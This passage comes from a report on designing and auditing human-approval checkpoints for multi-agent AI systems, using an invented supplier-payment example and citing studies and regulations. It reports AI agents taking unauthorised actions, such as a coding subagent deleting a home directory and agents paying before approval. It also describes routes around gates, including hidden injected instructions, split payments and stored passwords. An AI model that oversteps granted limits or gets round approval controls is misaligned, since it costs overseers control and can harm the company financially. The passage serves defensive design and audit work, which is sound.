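independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 votes. Five judges were worth about two. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

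Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the test deliberately included items they disagreed on, so some of the panel's errors are defensible readings. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a current panel would be on a clear question. But these features don't explain why the panel did so much worse than Kohli predicted for independent judges, because that prediction already accounted for the difficulty of the items.

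In the invented example with a shared cause, the correlation between any two models' errors is about 0.47. This is realistic but slightly pessimistic: in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 newer models on two sets of questions. Chen also proves that the average correlation does not determine how often all the models fail at once. That rate limits any vote, because a vote cannot select a right answer that no model gave. In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such cases, the margin of error is wide, roughly 3% to 8%. The problems were also open-ended, so the models could give different wrong answers, and a reviewer might have noticed that they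 disagreed.

Buying from several developers is the obvious remedy, but it seems to help only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a false claim with probability

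*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one checker with a model that accepts only 5% of false claims reduces that share from 4.2% to 2.9%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations, within and across model families, when they used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge claims. Mixing families lowered the rate of shared acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% under one way of reading that activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. A company choosing a second checker should therefore give accuracy priority over having a different developer.

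Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The company asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "supplier 218 has changed banks" and "supplier 218 has not changed banks". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But a convincing forgery would lead both models to accept the first statement and reject the second, so the test would miss the error. Because the models rely on the same evidence, a phone call to the supplier would probably help more than adding four models.

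### When the reviewer sees the vote

A clerk who was suspicious of a panel's verdict could keep the panel's shared mistakes from causing harm, but experiments suggest that people usually trust such verdicts.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether a person described in a short profile earned more than $50,000. They answered, saw advice from one or more AI advisers, and answered again. When three advisers all gave the wrong answer about income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. When one of the three disagreed with the wrong majority, they kept it 60% of the time. The pattern was similar for predictions about reoffending (42% and 75%) and dating (32% and 65%).

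About 30 people did each task with three advisers, which were simple statistical models whose explanations a language model had written. People were also more willing to accept correct advice when the advisers all agreed. Following a consensus is reasonable when consensus is a sign of accuracy. In two of the three tasks, people answered more accurately with three advisers than with one. Five advisers were no better than three.

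Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, removed that justification. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from one AI system, which assessed the photographs and the written specifications separately, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Showing the separate assessments still made people follow the advice more. They accepted correct verdicts more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but overrode wrong ones less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The display changed behaviour only when the two assessments agreed, so seeing them disagree did not make people more likely to override the verdict.

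A single AI adviser may be enough to persuade people if it agrees with what they already think. In a quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) gave teams of experienced players two AI advisers. When one adviser repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. Teams with AI still did better overall than either people or AI alone, so this is a reason to present the advice differently rather than do without it.

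Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the models' separate assessments only when they conflict. That might reduce false reassurance, although a regular user would soon learn that the models agree whenever no assessments appear. For a change of bank details, the clerk could again commit to an answer first, then read the strongest objection before seeing the models' vote count. The vote alone should never release the payment, because if three matching answers counted as approval, a forger would need to fool only three similar models.

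### How a restriction disappears

When models act as well as advise, a mistake can take effect before a person sees it. Suppose the clerk tells an orchestrator, "Prepare today's invoices for payment, but don't pay anything." The orchestrator passes the invoice from supplier 218 to a subagent with the message "Process this invoice and complete the payment." Because the subagent doesn't receive the clerk's instruction, its input suggests that the user wants the invoice paid.

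*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

Xu and colleagues wrote 600 ordinary office tasks to measure how often such failures happen without an attacker. Each task includes work to complete and actions that the user has reserved for later approval. In one task, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue or post anything before the user approves. The tool for issuing payments is available throughout, so the instruction is the only thing stopping the agents from using it early. Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with supervisors directing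 workers, and with groups of equal agents that could pass work to each other.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1% or less |
| Groups of equal agents | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| One level of supervisors, two workers | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors, eight workers | 19.8% |

Supervised teams completed about 97% of tasks, compared with 86% for groups of equals. But going from one level of supervisors to three raised the completion rate by only 4.6 percentage points, while unauthorised actions rose sevenfold.

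The larger teams had more levels, agents and handoffs, so the experiment can't show which of these made the results worse. The number of handoffs could explain most of the difference. The smallest team has two links between agents and the largest has 14. If every link carried the same independent risk and each run used each link once, a rate of 2.7% for two links would imply about 17% for 14.

A team with a strong lead model and weaker workers took unauthorised actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team made up only of the strong model. A company that tests only its lead model could therefore badly underestimate the risk of the whole system.

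### Checks at both ends of a handoff

Anthropic checks subagents in Claude Code's auto mode twice, first when the orchestrator delegates a task. At that point the automated reviewer has both the user's request and the orchestrator's proposed instruction, so it can detect that the clerk never asked for a payment and block the handoff. A check inside the subagent would come too late, because there the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message and the task looks fully authorised.

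The second check happens when the subagent returns its results, because a subagent that started out harmless may have read a web page with hidden instructions while working. The reviewer checks everything the subagent did and, if it finds a problem, adds a warning to the results before the orchestrator reads them. It doesn't discard the results, and it can't undo actions the subagent has already taken, such as making a payment. So each action still needs its own check before it runs, which auto mode also provides.

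Xu and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which software compares every pending action with the user's original request, however many handoffs came before. The software can allow the action, deny it or require confirmation. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The check depends on storing the original request where the agents can't change it. It also can't make a vague request precise. If the clerk wrote "deal with today's invoices", the software couldn't reliably determine whether that included authorising payment.

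### Permissions that shrink, approvals that keep their origin

The other approach is to limit what each agent can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, calls it "authority drift" when permissions become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace as agents pass work along. The remedy is to let each handoff narrow a permission but never widen it. The hypothetical orchestrator might have permission to pay approved suppliers up to €10,000 until five o'clock. It could then let a subagent pay supplier 218 up to €3,200, at the account ending in 4417, until noon. Software outside both agents has to calculate the new permission as the overlap between what the orchestrator holds and what it tries to pass on. Otherwise the orchestrator could, by mistake, grant permissions it doesn't have.

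*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires such limits to hold even if an attacker controls everything an agent writes. The agent must still be unable to exceed the authority it received or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and it must leave a trail that identifies it. Of four widely used agent frameworks, three had no built-in way to confine delegated authority and one had a partial one. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), research on delegation has mostly addressed when to delegate and to whom, and has largely left open what the subagent may use.

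Narrowing can also make a policy too strict. Xu and colleagues tested a policy that could only become stricter as it passed down the chain. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Perhaps each handoff dropped a permission that a later step needed. The result is a reason not to rely on the chain alone to carry the user's wishes, but fixed limits on sums, accounts and times are much easier to pass on accurately. A sensible design would enforce those limits in software and compare the action with the original request.

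An approval should also record who made the original request, what it said, which agents passed it on, and when the approval expires. The clerk's screen might then show that a payments subagent requested a €3,200 payment on the orchestrator's instruction, and that the original instruction was "don't pay anything". Seeing the original instruction would let the clerk spot the mistake immediately. Without it, the clerk would see an ordinary payment to a familiar supplier.

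### Three payments of €4,000

A permission that narrows at every handoff can still allow too much in total. An orchestrator with a €10,000 limit could give three subagents limits of €4,000 each, which would let them spend €12,000 together.

Suppose the invented company requires approval for any payment of €5,000 or more, and it receives a forged invoice in the name of a supplier it already uses. The invoice is for €12,000, payable in three instalments. The orchestrator assigns each instalment to a different subagent, and each subagent requests a €4,000 payment. The requests are checked separately and each is below the limit, so the company pays €12,000 without anyone approving it. None of the agents has to be malicious, since orchestrators are meant to divide work. Reviewing one subagent's history wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would show only one €4,000 payment.

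The software that executes payments is the one place that all three requests must pass through, so the company should keep a running total there. If *T* is the amount already paid to a supplier without approval in the past 30 days and *x* is the new payment, the payment runs only if

*T* + *x* < €5,000.

| Request (invented example) | Already paid | Total if it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A, €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 | Runs |
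| Subagent B, €4,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 | Held |
| Subagent C, €4,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 | Held |

The running total stops the split, but only after the first €4,000 has gone out. If payments leave in a daily batch, the software can add up all three before the bank collects any, and hold the whole €12,000.

The software must check the total and update it in one indivisible step. If the three requests arrive together and each reads a total of €0 before the others have updated it, all three will pass. A payment whose outcome is unknown should count as spent until someone finds out what happened.

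Adding up payments by bank account fails if the forger names three accounts, so totals for each supplier and each invoice are safer. These totals will also delay some honest payments. Two genuine €3,000 bills from one supplier in a month will trigger a review, which costs the company €10 on the earlier assumptions.

Disclosures are harder to track across several agents than spending is. One subagent might look up a supplier's prices, another might put them in a spreadsheet, and a third might email the spreadsheet to a rival, each doing only what it is allowed to do. The survey of authorisation methods recommends tracking where information came from and where it may go, as well as who holds which permission. The software could label the prices as internal and hold any email that contains labelled material. But if an agent rewrites the prices in its own words, the software can keep the label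 only by applying it to everything the agent writes after reading them, which would also hold many harmless emails.

### Branches that carry on while one waits

When a single agent needs approval, its work can stop. In a team, one branch may wait while the others continue. Suppose one subagent is waiting for the clerk to approve a change to supplier 218's bank details, a second is preparing this week's payment to that supplier, and a third is writing to tell the supplier that the change is complete. If the third subagent sends its message before the clerk approves the change, the message will be false. If the second pays before then, the money goes to the old account, which is right if the request is forged but may be wrong if it is genuine.

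Stopping every branch would avoid both problems, but it would delay dozens of invoices from other suppliers and pressure the clerk to approve quickly. The company could instead hold only the actions that depend on the pending decision. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the software would hold payments to that supplier and messages about the change, but continue with lookups and other suppliers' invoices. If the clerk refused the change, the software would cancel the message and release the payment to the old account.

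Software should work out these dependencies from the records each action touches. An orchestrator asked to list them might miss one or treat the payment as urgent. The clerk's refusal also has to reach every branch. If it exists only in one subagent's conversation, the orchestrator can give the same job to another subagent, which will request approval again with no record of the refusal.

Approvals also go out of date faster in a team, because more agents are changing the records they depend on. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance per hour of altering a fact that a pending request depends on. Over a four-hour wait, the request has about an 8% chance of going out of date with one other agent and about a 55% chance with ten. The check just before execution, a precaution for a lone agent, therefore becomes routine in a team.

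An approval can also remain valid after its task ends. If the clerk cancels the invoice run, the cancellation has to reach every unused approval, as with the stop button, including one held by a subagent three handoffs down. The authorisation survey lists cancellation across several handoffs as an open problem, so a short expiry time is a useful fallback for any approval the cancellation fails to reach.

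### More agents, more requests

A larger team of agents also sends more approval requests. Suppose each agent sends two requests an hour to the reviewer from the earlier example, who handles 15 an hour. Going from five agents to seven raises the average time to a decision from 12 minutes to an hour. Adding an eighth to speed up the work would make requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the backlog would keep growing.

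People can't also check every handoff. The largest team in the experiment by Xu and colleagues has 14 links, so checking each at delegation and return would mean 28 checks per task. At four minutes each, the checks would take nearly two hours. Automated reviewers have to do most of this checking, even though they may make the same mistakes as the agents.

Using fewer agents would help. The single agent in that experiment took unauthorised actions in no more than 1% of tasks, so a company that processes 20 payments a day may have little reason to use a team. If it does use a team, the software can combine related requests before they reach the clerk. If three subagents each request €4,000 against one invoice, the clerk should see a single request for €12,000, so that they make one decision instead of three and know the total. The software should match requests by supplier and invoice number,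 because an orchestrator that split the payment by mistake may also describe it as three separate bills.

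## Testing a checkpoint and meeting the law

A finance director who has to sign off the hypothetical invoice company's checkpoint needs evidence that it will hold a change of bank details, as well as a diagram of where the change should wait. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, separates deciding whether an action may proceed from enforcing that decision. Its author argues that many companies can already make the decision, but their software scores a risk without stopping the workflow. The author expects auditors to ask whether enforcement existed when the decision was made, rather than whether a policy document existed beforehand. To answer that question, an auditor has to try to get past the checkpoint.

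### Every route to the effect

The audit starts from the effect, here a payment to an account the company has never paid before, and works backwards. The auditor asks the database administrator which logins can write to the supplier table, and the bank which payment instructions it accepts and from whom. A list of the agent's tools is a worse starting point because it omits anything nobody meant the agent to use, such as a password left in an old script.

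| Route (invented example) | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-update tool | Propose a new account number | The change waits |
| New-supplier tool | Add a supplier with a similar name | The addition waits |
| Payment tool | Enter an account number that differs from the record | The payment waits or fails |
| Shell command | Search the agent's machine for passwords and try them | The database refuses the connection |
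| Nightly import | Put an altered supplier file in the folder | The import waits |
| Subagent | Delegate the change | The change waits |

The auditor runs these tests on a copy of the system and sends the requests straight to the tools, because a well-behaved agent might decline to make them and so hide a missing gate. The auditor then checks whether the record changed or the money moved, since the gate's log can't include an action that bypassed the gate.

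*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), advises companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It recommends that both people and AI systems test the controls by attacking them before deployment, but that AI systems be used only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

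A test in Singapore shows how to check controls systematically. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an agent at City Developments Limited, a property company, would give employees data they had no right to see. Knovel tried seven user accounts with each of four kinds of data and approached forbidden topics indirectly over several turns. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether the agent would fill in the rest. The test concerned access to data, but a similar grid of user accounts and routes to a payment would suit a payment checkpoint.

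### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the auditor makes 300 attempts and no unapproved action runs. If the true rate of unapproved execution is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is 0.99% for 300 trials. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3/*n*, so 30 clean trials put the limit at about 10% and 3,000 put it at about 0.1%.

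This holds only if the trials represent the routes that real actions take. Suppose all 300 trials went through the supplier-update tool, but one real change in 50 arrives through the nightly import, which has no gate. Then 2% of changes run without approval, twice the supposed maximum. Dividing the trials equally among the six routes would reveal the missing gate, but 50 clean trials on a route show only that its rate of unapproved changes is below about 6%.

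A gate written in code will usually treat identical requests identically, so testing it with 50 varied requests reveals more than repeating one request 50 times. A single unapproved execution in 300 trials is also more serious than a 0.3% failure rate implies, because an attacker who finds out how it happened can repeat it at will.

### Breaking the approval service

The auditor next submits a change of bank details, breaks something, and watches the supplier record. It should stay the same in each of these cases:

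- The approval service stops before the clerk answers.
- The execution program loses its connection to the approval service.
- An approval expires, and the agent then tries to use it.
- Somebody changes one digit of the account number after the clerk approves.
- Hundreds of routine requests fill the clerk's queue.

IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval system fails. Its examples include a supervisor who cannot be reached and a new kind of action that no approval policy covers, so the auditor should test both. According to the ISACA article, the gate becomes a new point of failure if nobody has defined what happens then. The auditor should keep watching after the approval system comes back, because software may release all its stored requests at once.

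The stop button needs its own test. Stanford Law School's blog post *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) points out that shutting down an agent does not recall the subagents it has already given tasks and keys. The auditor should press the button while a subagent holds an unused approval, then check that no payment goes out.

### Planting bad proposals

Even if software holds every change for approval, the safeguard still depends on the clerk who reviews each change. The auditor therefore also plants fake bad proposals and counts how many the clerk refuses.

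Suppose the clerk refuses 30 of 40. The catch rate in the test is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could be some way off. A standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the plausible range:

(*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *c* = 0.75, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is roughly 60% to 86%.

How precise the estimate must be depends on what the company has to decide. On the earlier assumptions, reviewing a change of bank details pays for itself at a catch rate of 5%, and reviewing a large payment at 25%. The bottom of the range is well above both, so the company can keep the two checkpoints without further tests. To know the catch rate to within five percentage points, it would need about 290 cases.

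At one fake change every two weeks, collecting even 40 takes more than a year and a half. If the auditor planted all 40 in a single month, about two-thirds of the requests would be fake, because the agent proposes only one real change each working day. The clerk would soon notice, and the test would overstate how alert the clerk is in an ordinary month.

The overall catch rate can also hide a weakness. If the clerk caught all 20 crude forgeries and ten of the 20 good ones, the overall rate would still be 75%, but the rate for good forgeries would be 50%, with a range of roughly 30% to 70%. The auditor should also count how many honest requests the clerk refused.

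### Reading real decisions

A random sample of past decisions is a poor way to find fraud. If 0.5% of requests are bad, a sample of 60 has only about a 26% chance of containing even one.

Reviewing a sample of past requests is a much better way to find out how people decide. For each request, the auditor looks up what the clerk saw, whether the clerk phoned the supplier, and whether the phone number was already on file. The auditor then checks that the clerk approved the same change that ran. If all 60 sampled records include a phone call, the share of all requests without one is probably below about 5%.

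### Who can change the settings

Finally, the auditor lists everyone who can edit the rules, switch the permission mode, grant exceptions, install a new version of the gate or delete its log. The agent's own login should not be on the list. One person from each group then tries, without help, to turn off the checkpoint on a test copy. If the finance director succeeds, the control is still structural relative to the agent, but it depends on the director choosing not to turn it off, and the sign-off should state this.

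Remembered approvals count as settings too. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which can permanently remember an approval for a shell command. It can also require fresh approval when a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file. An auditor should test variations like this as well as exact repeats.

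Audit results go out of date. IMDA recommends a review whenever the model, the tools or the business setting changes. A new tool may create a way around the checkpoint, and a new model may write more persuasive approval requests, so the company should repeat whichever tests the change affects.

### What a 98% approval rate means

Suppose two clerks each handle 1,000 real requests, of which five are bad, and each approves 980.

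| Invented example | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Bad requests refused | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Good requests refused | 16 of 995 | 20 of 995 |
| Median time per decision | 4 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Typical reason given | "Called the number on file, spoke to accounts" | "OK" |
| Planted cases caught | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The approval rate is the same for a useful reviewer and a useless one. The numbers of bad and good requests refused would distinguish the two, but the company rarely knows these numbers because it may never discover that an approved request was bad, so it has to rely on the last three rows.

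Planted cases are the best of these because the auditor knows the right answer. Review time is informative mainly when it is impossibly short. Nobody can phone a supplier in nine seconds, but four minutes may only mean that the request stayed open while the clerk did something else. Reasons help if they contain something the auditor can check, such as a call that also appears in the phone records, since a clerk can paste the same sentence into every box.

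Singapore's IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and which reviewers decide very differently from the rest. It treats few rejections as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, so TinyFish is wrong to assert that a 98% approval rate satisfies every framework it faces. A low rejection rate is a reasonable reason to investigate, but a required minimum would be a bad target, because a clerk who had to refuse 5% of requests could do so by refusing harmless ones.

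TinyFish also cites engineering guidance that people should handle 10% to 15% of an agent's work, and infers that any checkpoint passing more than 85% of requests is in the wrong place. TinyFish confuses the share of work that reaches a person with the share that the person refuses. For example, changes to bank details deserve review even if 99.5% of them are honest.

### What the rules ask for

A company can pass all these tests without meeting its legal duties, and it can meet those duties with a checkpoint that would fail the tests. The main texts differ on whether an action must wait for human approval or people need only be able to intervene, and on whether anyone has to show that intervention works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is law, but its obligations do not apply yet. The Singaporean and American documents are guidance.

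| Text | Pause before the action | Ability to intervene | Evidence that intervention works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Only for some biometric identification | Required | No specific test |
| IMDA's framework | Recommended for sensitive and irreversible actions | Recommended | Tests before deployment, regular audits of reviewers |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Not among the technical controls | Recommended | Attack tests and drills |

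On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), so international rules may follow.

### Article 14 and its new dates

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It would cover an agent that shortlists job applicants, but probably not one that pays suppliers.

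The people who oversee those systems must be able to understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". For an agent that makes payments, a safe state would presumably mean that no payment is half made and no unused approval can release a payment later.

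The article also addresses automation bias by requiring the provider to enable overseers to keep in mind that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This is a modest demand, because awareness of a risk may not lead to closer review. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents reviewed actions no more closely than others did.

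Article 14 requires a pause only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A company using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Otherwise the provider may build oversight measures into the system, name measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A staff rule to check the output could therefore count as a measure, although it is only a dispositional control. The article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but sets no catch rate or test. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whose analysis TinyFish cites, argues that the article will succeed only if those who apply it allow for people's cognitive limits and automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with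 Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that some evidence of compliance may come from neighbouring articles on record-keeping and technical documentation. However, a log showing that a clerk clicked "approve" does not prove that the clerk would have caught a forgery.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, is now 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, explains that the dates moved because the technical standards and the Commission's guidelines were not ready. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

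The missing standards matter most for teams of agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a standard must define effective oversight for a chain of agents that delegate to one another, where no person sees the intermediate results. The draft international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is voluntary and does not treat such a chain as a single system. A company that wants its multi-agent system to comply in December 2027 therefore has to work out for itself where people should see the work.

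### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework, last updated in June 2026, comes closest to describing a checkpoint where an action waits for approval. IMDA asks organisations to define the points that need human approval, especially for high-stakes and irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. Before deployment, organisations should test whether the agent seeks approval when required.

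In the framework, IMDA also prefers structural controls for riskier actions. It advises organisations to block a tool or allow only read access, rather than instruct an agent not to use it. It accepts model-based safeguards for risks that fixed rules can't easily describe, such as harmful content. An organisation that followed all this advice would already have done much of the audit, and the natural next step would be to add planted cases.

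*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a separate document, proposes relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is difficult for costly actions because they need so much proof. On the earlier assumptions, with a catch rate of 60%, reviewing a change of bank details pays for itself whenever more than about 0.04% of proposals are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than that, the agent would have to propose about 7,200 changes without a mistake, which would take almost 30 years at one per working day. Approval requirements for lookups and record edits can be relaxed quickly, but for rare and expensive actions the company would do better to reduce the possible loss, for example by delaying the first payment to a new account.

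### What the American documents cover

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA appeared in October 2026. They use the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to use it for AI. They are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The technical controls include minimal access, a monitored gateway for network traffic, automated enforcement of a control policy, and a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. They are mainly for containing and stopping an agent, and don't include human approval of individual actions.

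The document also defines the incidents that organisations should prepare for, but the definition leaves a gap for a company like the invented one. A control incident is a significant action that breaks the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If the clerk refuses a change and the agent creates a duplicate supplier to get around the refusal, that is a control incident. If the agent obeys instructions hidden in a forged email, the attacker instructed it, so this is not a control incident, although it may be an ordinary security incident. The company should record both kinds, since it loses the money either way. It should also record near-misses, such as an agent that tried to write directly to the database and failed only because the password had expired.

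More specific guidance is still being developed. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned sets of security controls for single agents and for teams of agents. As of 20 October 2026, only an outline for predictive AI was available. In February, NIST also launched an initiative to support agent standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, NIST recognised at the launch that meaningful real-time human oversight is practically impossible for long-running autonomous processes. This is a good reason not to expect a future standard to require approval of every action, though it could still require approval of a few.

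### A checkpoint that looks back

Some guidance uses the word "checkpoint" for a review that may come too late. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* reports that in February 2026, Nada Madkour and colleagues at UC Berkeley published a risk-management profile for AI agents that extends NIST's general framework for AI risk. The profile recommends human oversight checkpoints triggered by conditions such as how long an agent has worked unsupervised, how many calls it has made to other software, or a request outside its scope.

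The Stanford Law School post objects that these checkpoints are retrospective because the agent has already made the decisions that matter by the time a threshold trips. It contrasts them with an approval requirement, which is prospective because a person must authorise specified high-risk actions before they run. The objection is right for thresholds based on time or volume. If the invoice agent pauses after every 50 calls and changes a supplier's account on the twelfth, the clerk will not see the change until 38 calls later.

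That criticism is too strong if applied to the whole profile. Software can detect a request outside the agent's scope before carrying it out. The profile also recommends that organisations define specific checkpoints in the workflow where human oversight is required, according to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which allows them to put one before a payment.

In practice, each tool call is a discrete step where a checkpoint can fit, however many agents led up to it. The post's author, who is promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls, also argues that agents don't work in discrete steps. If that were true, it would defeat the author's own approval requirement, which also has to hold a particular action. An auditor can find out which kind of checkpoint a company has built by comparing the times of the approval and the effect in the log, because the approval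 has to come first.
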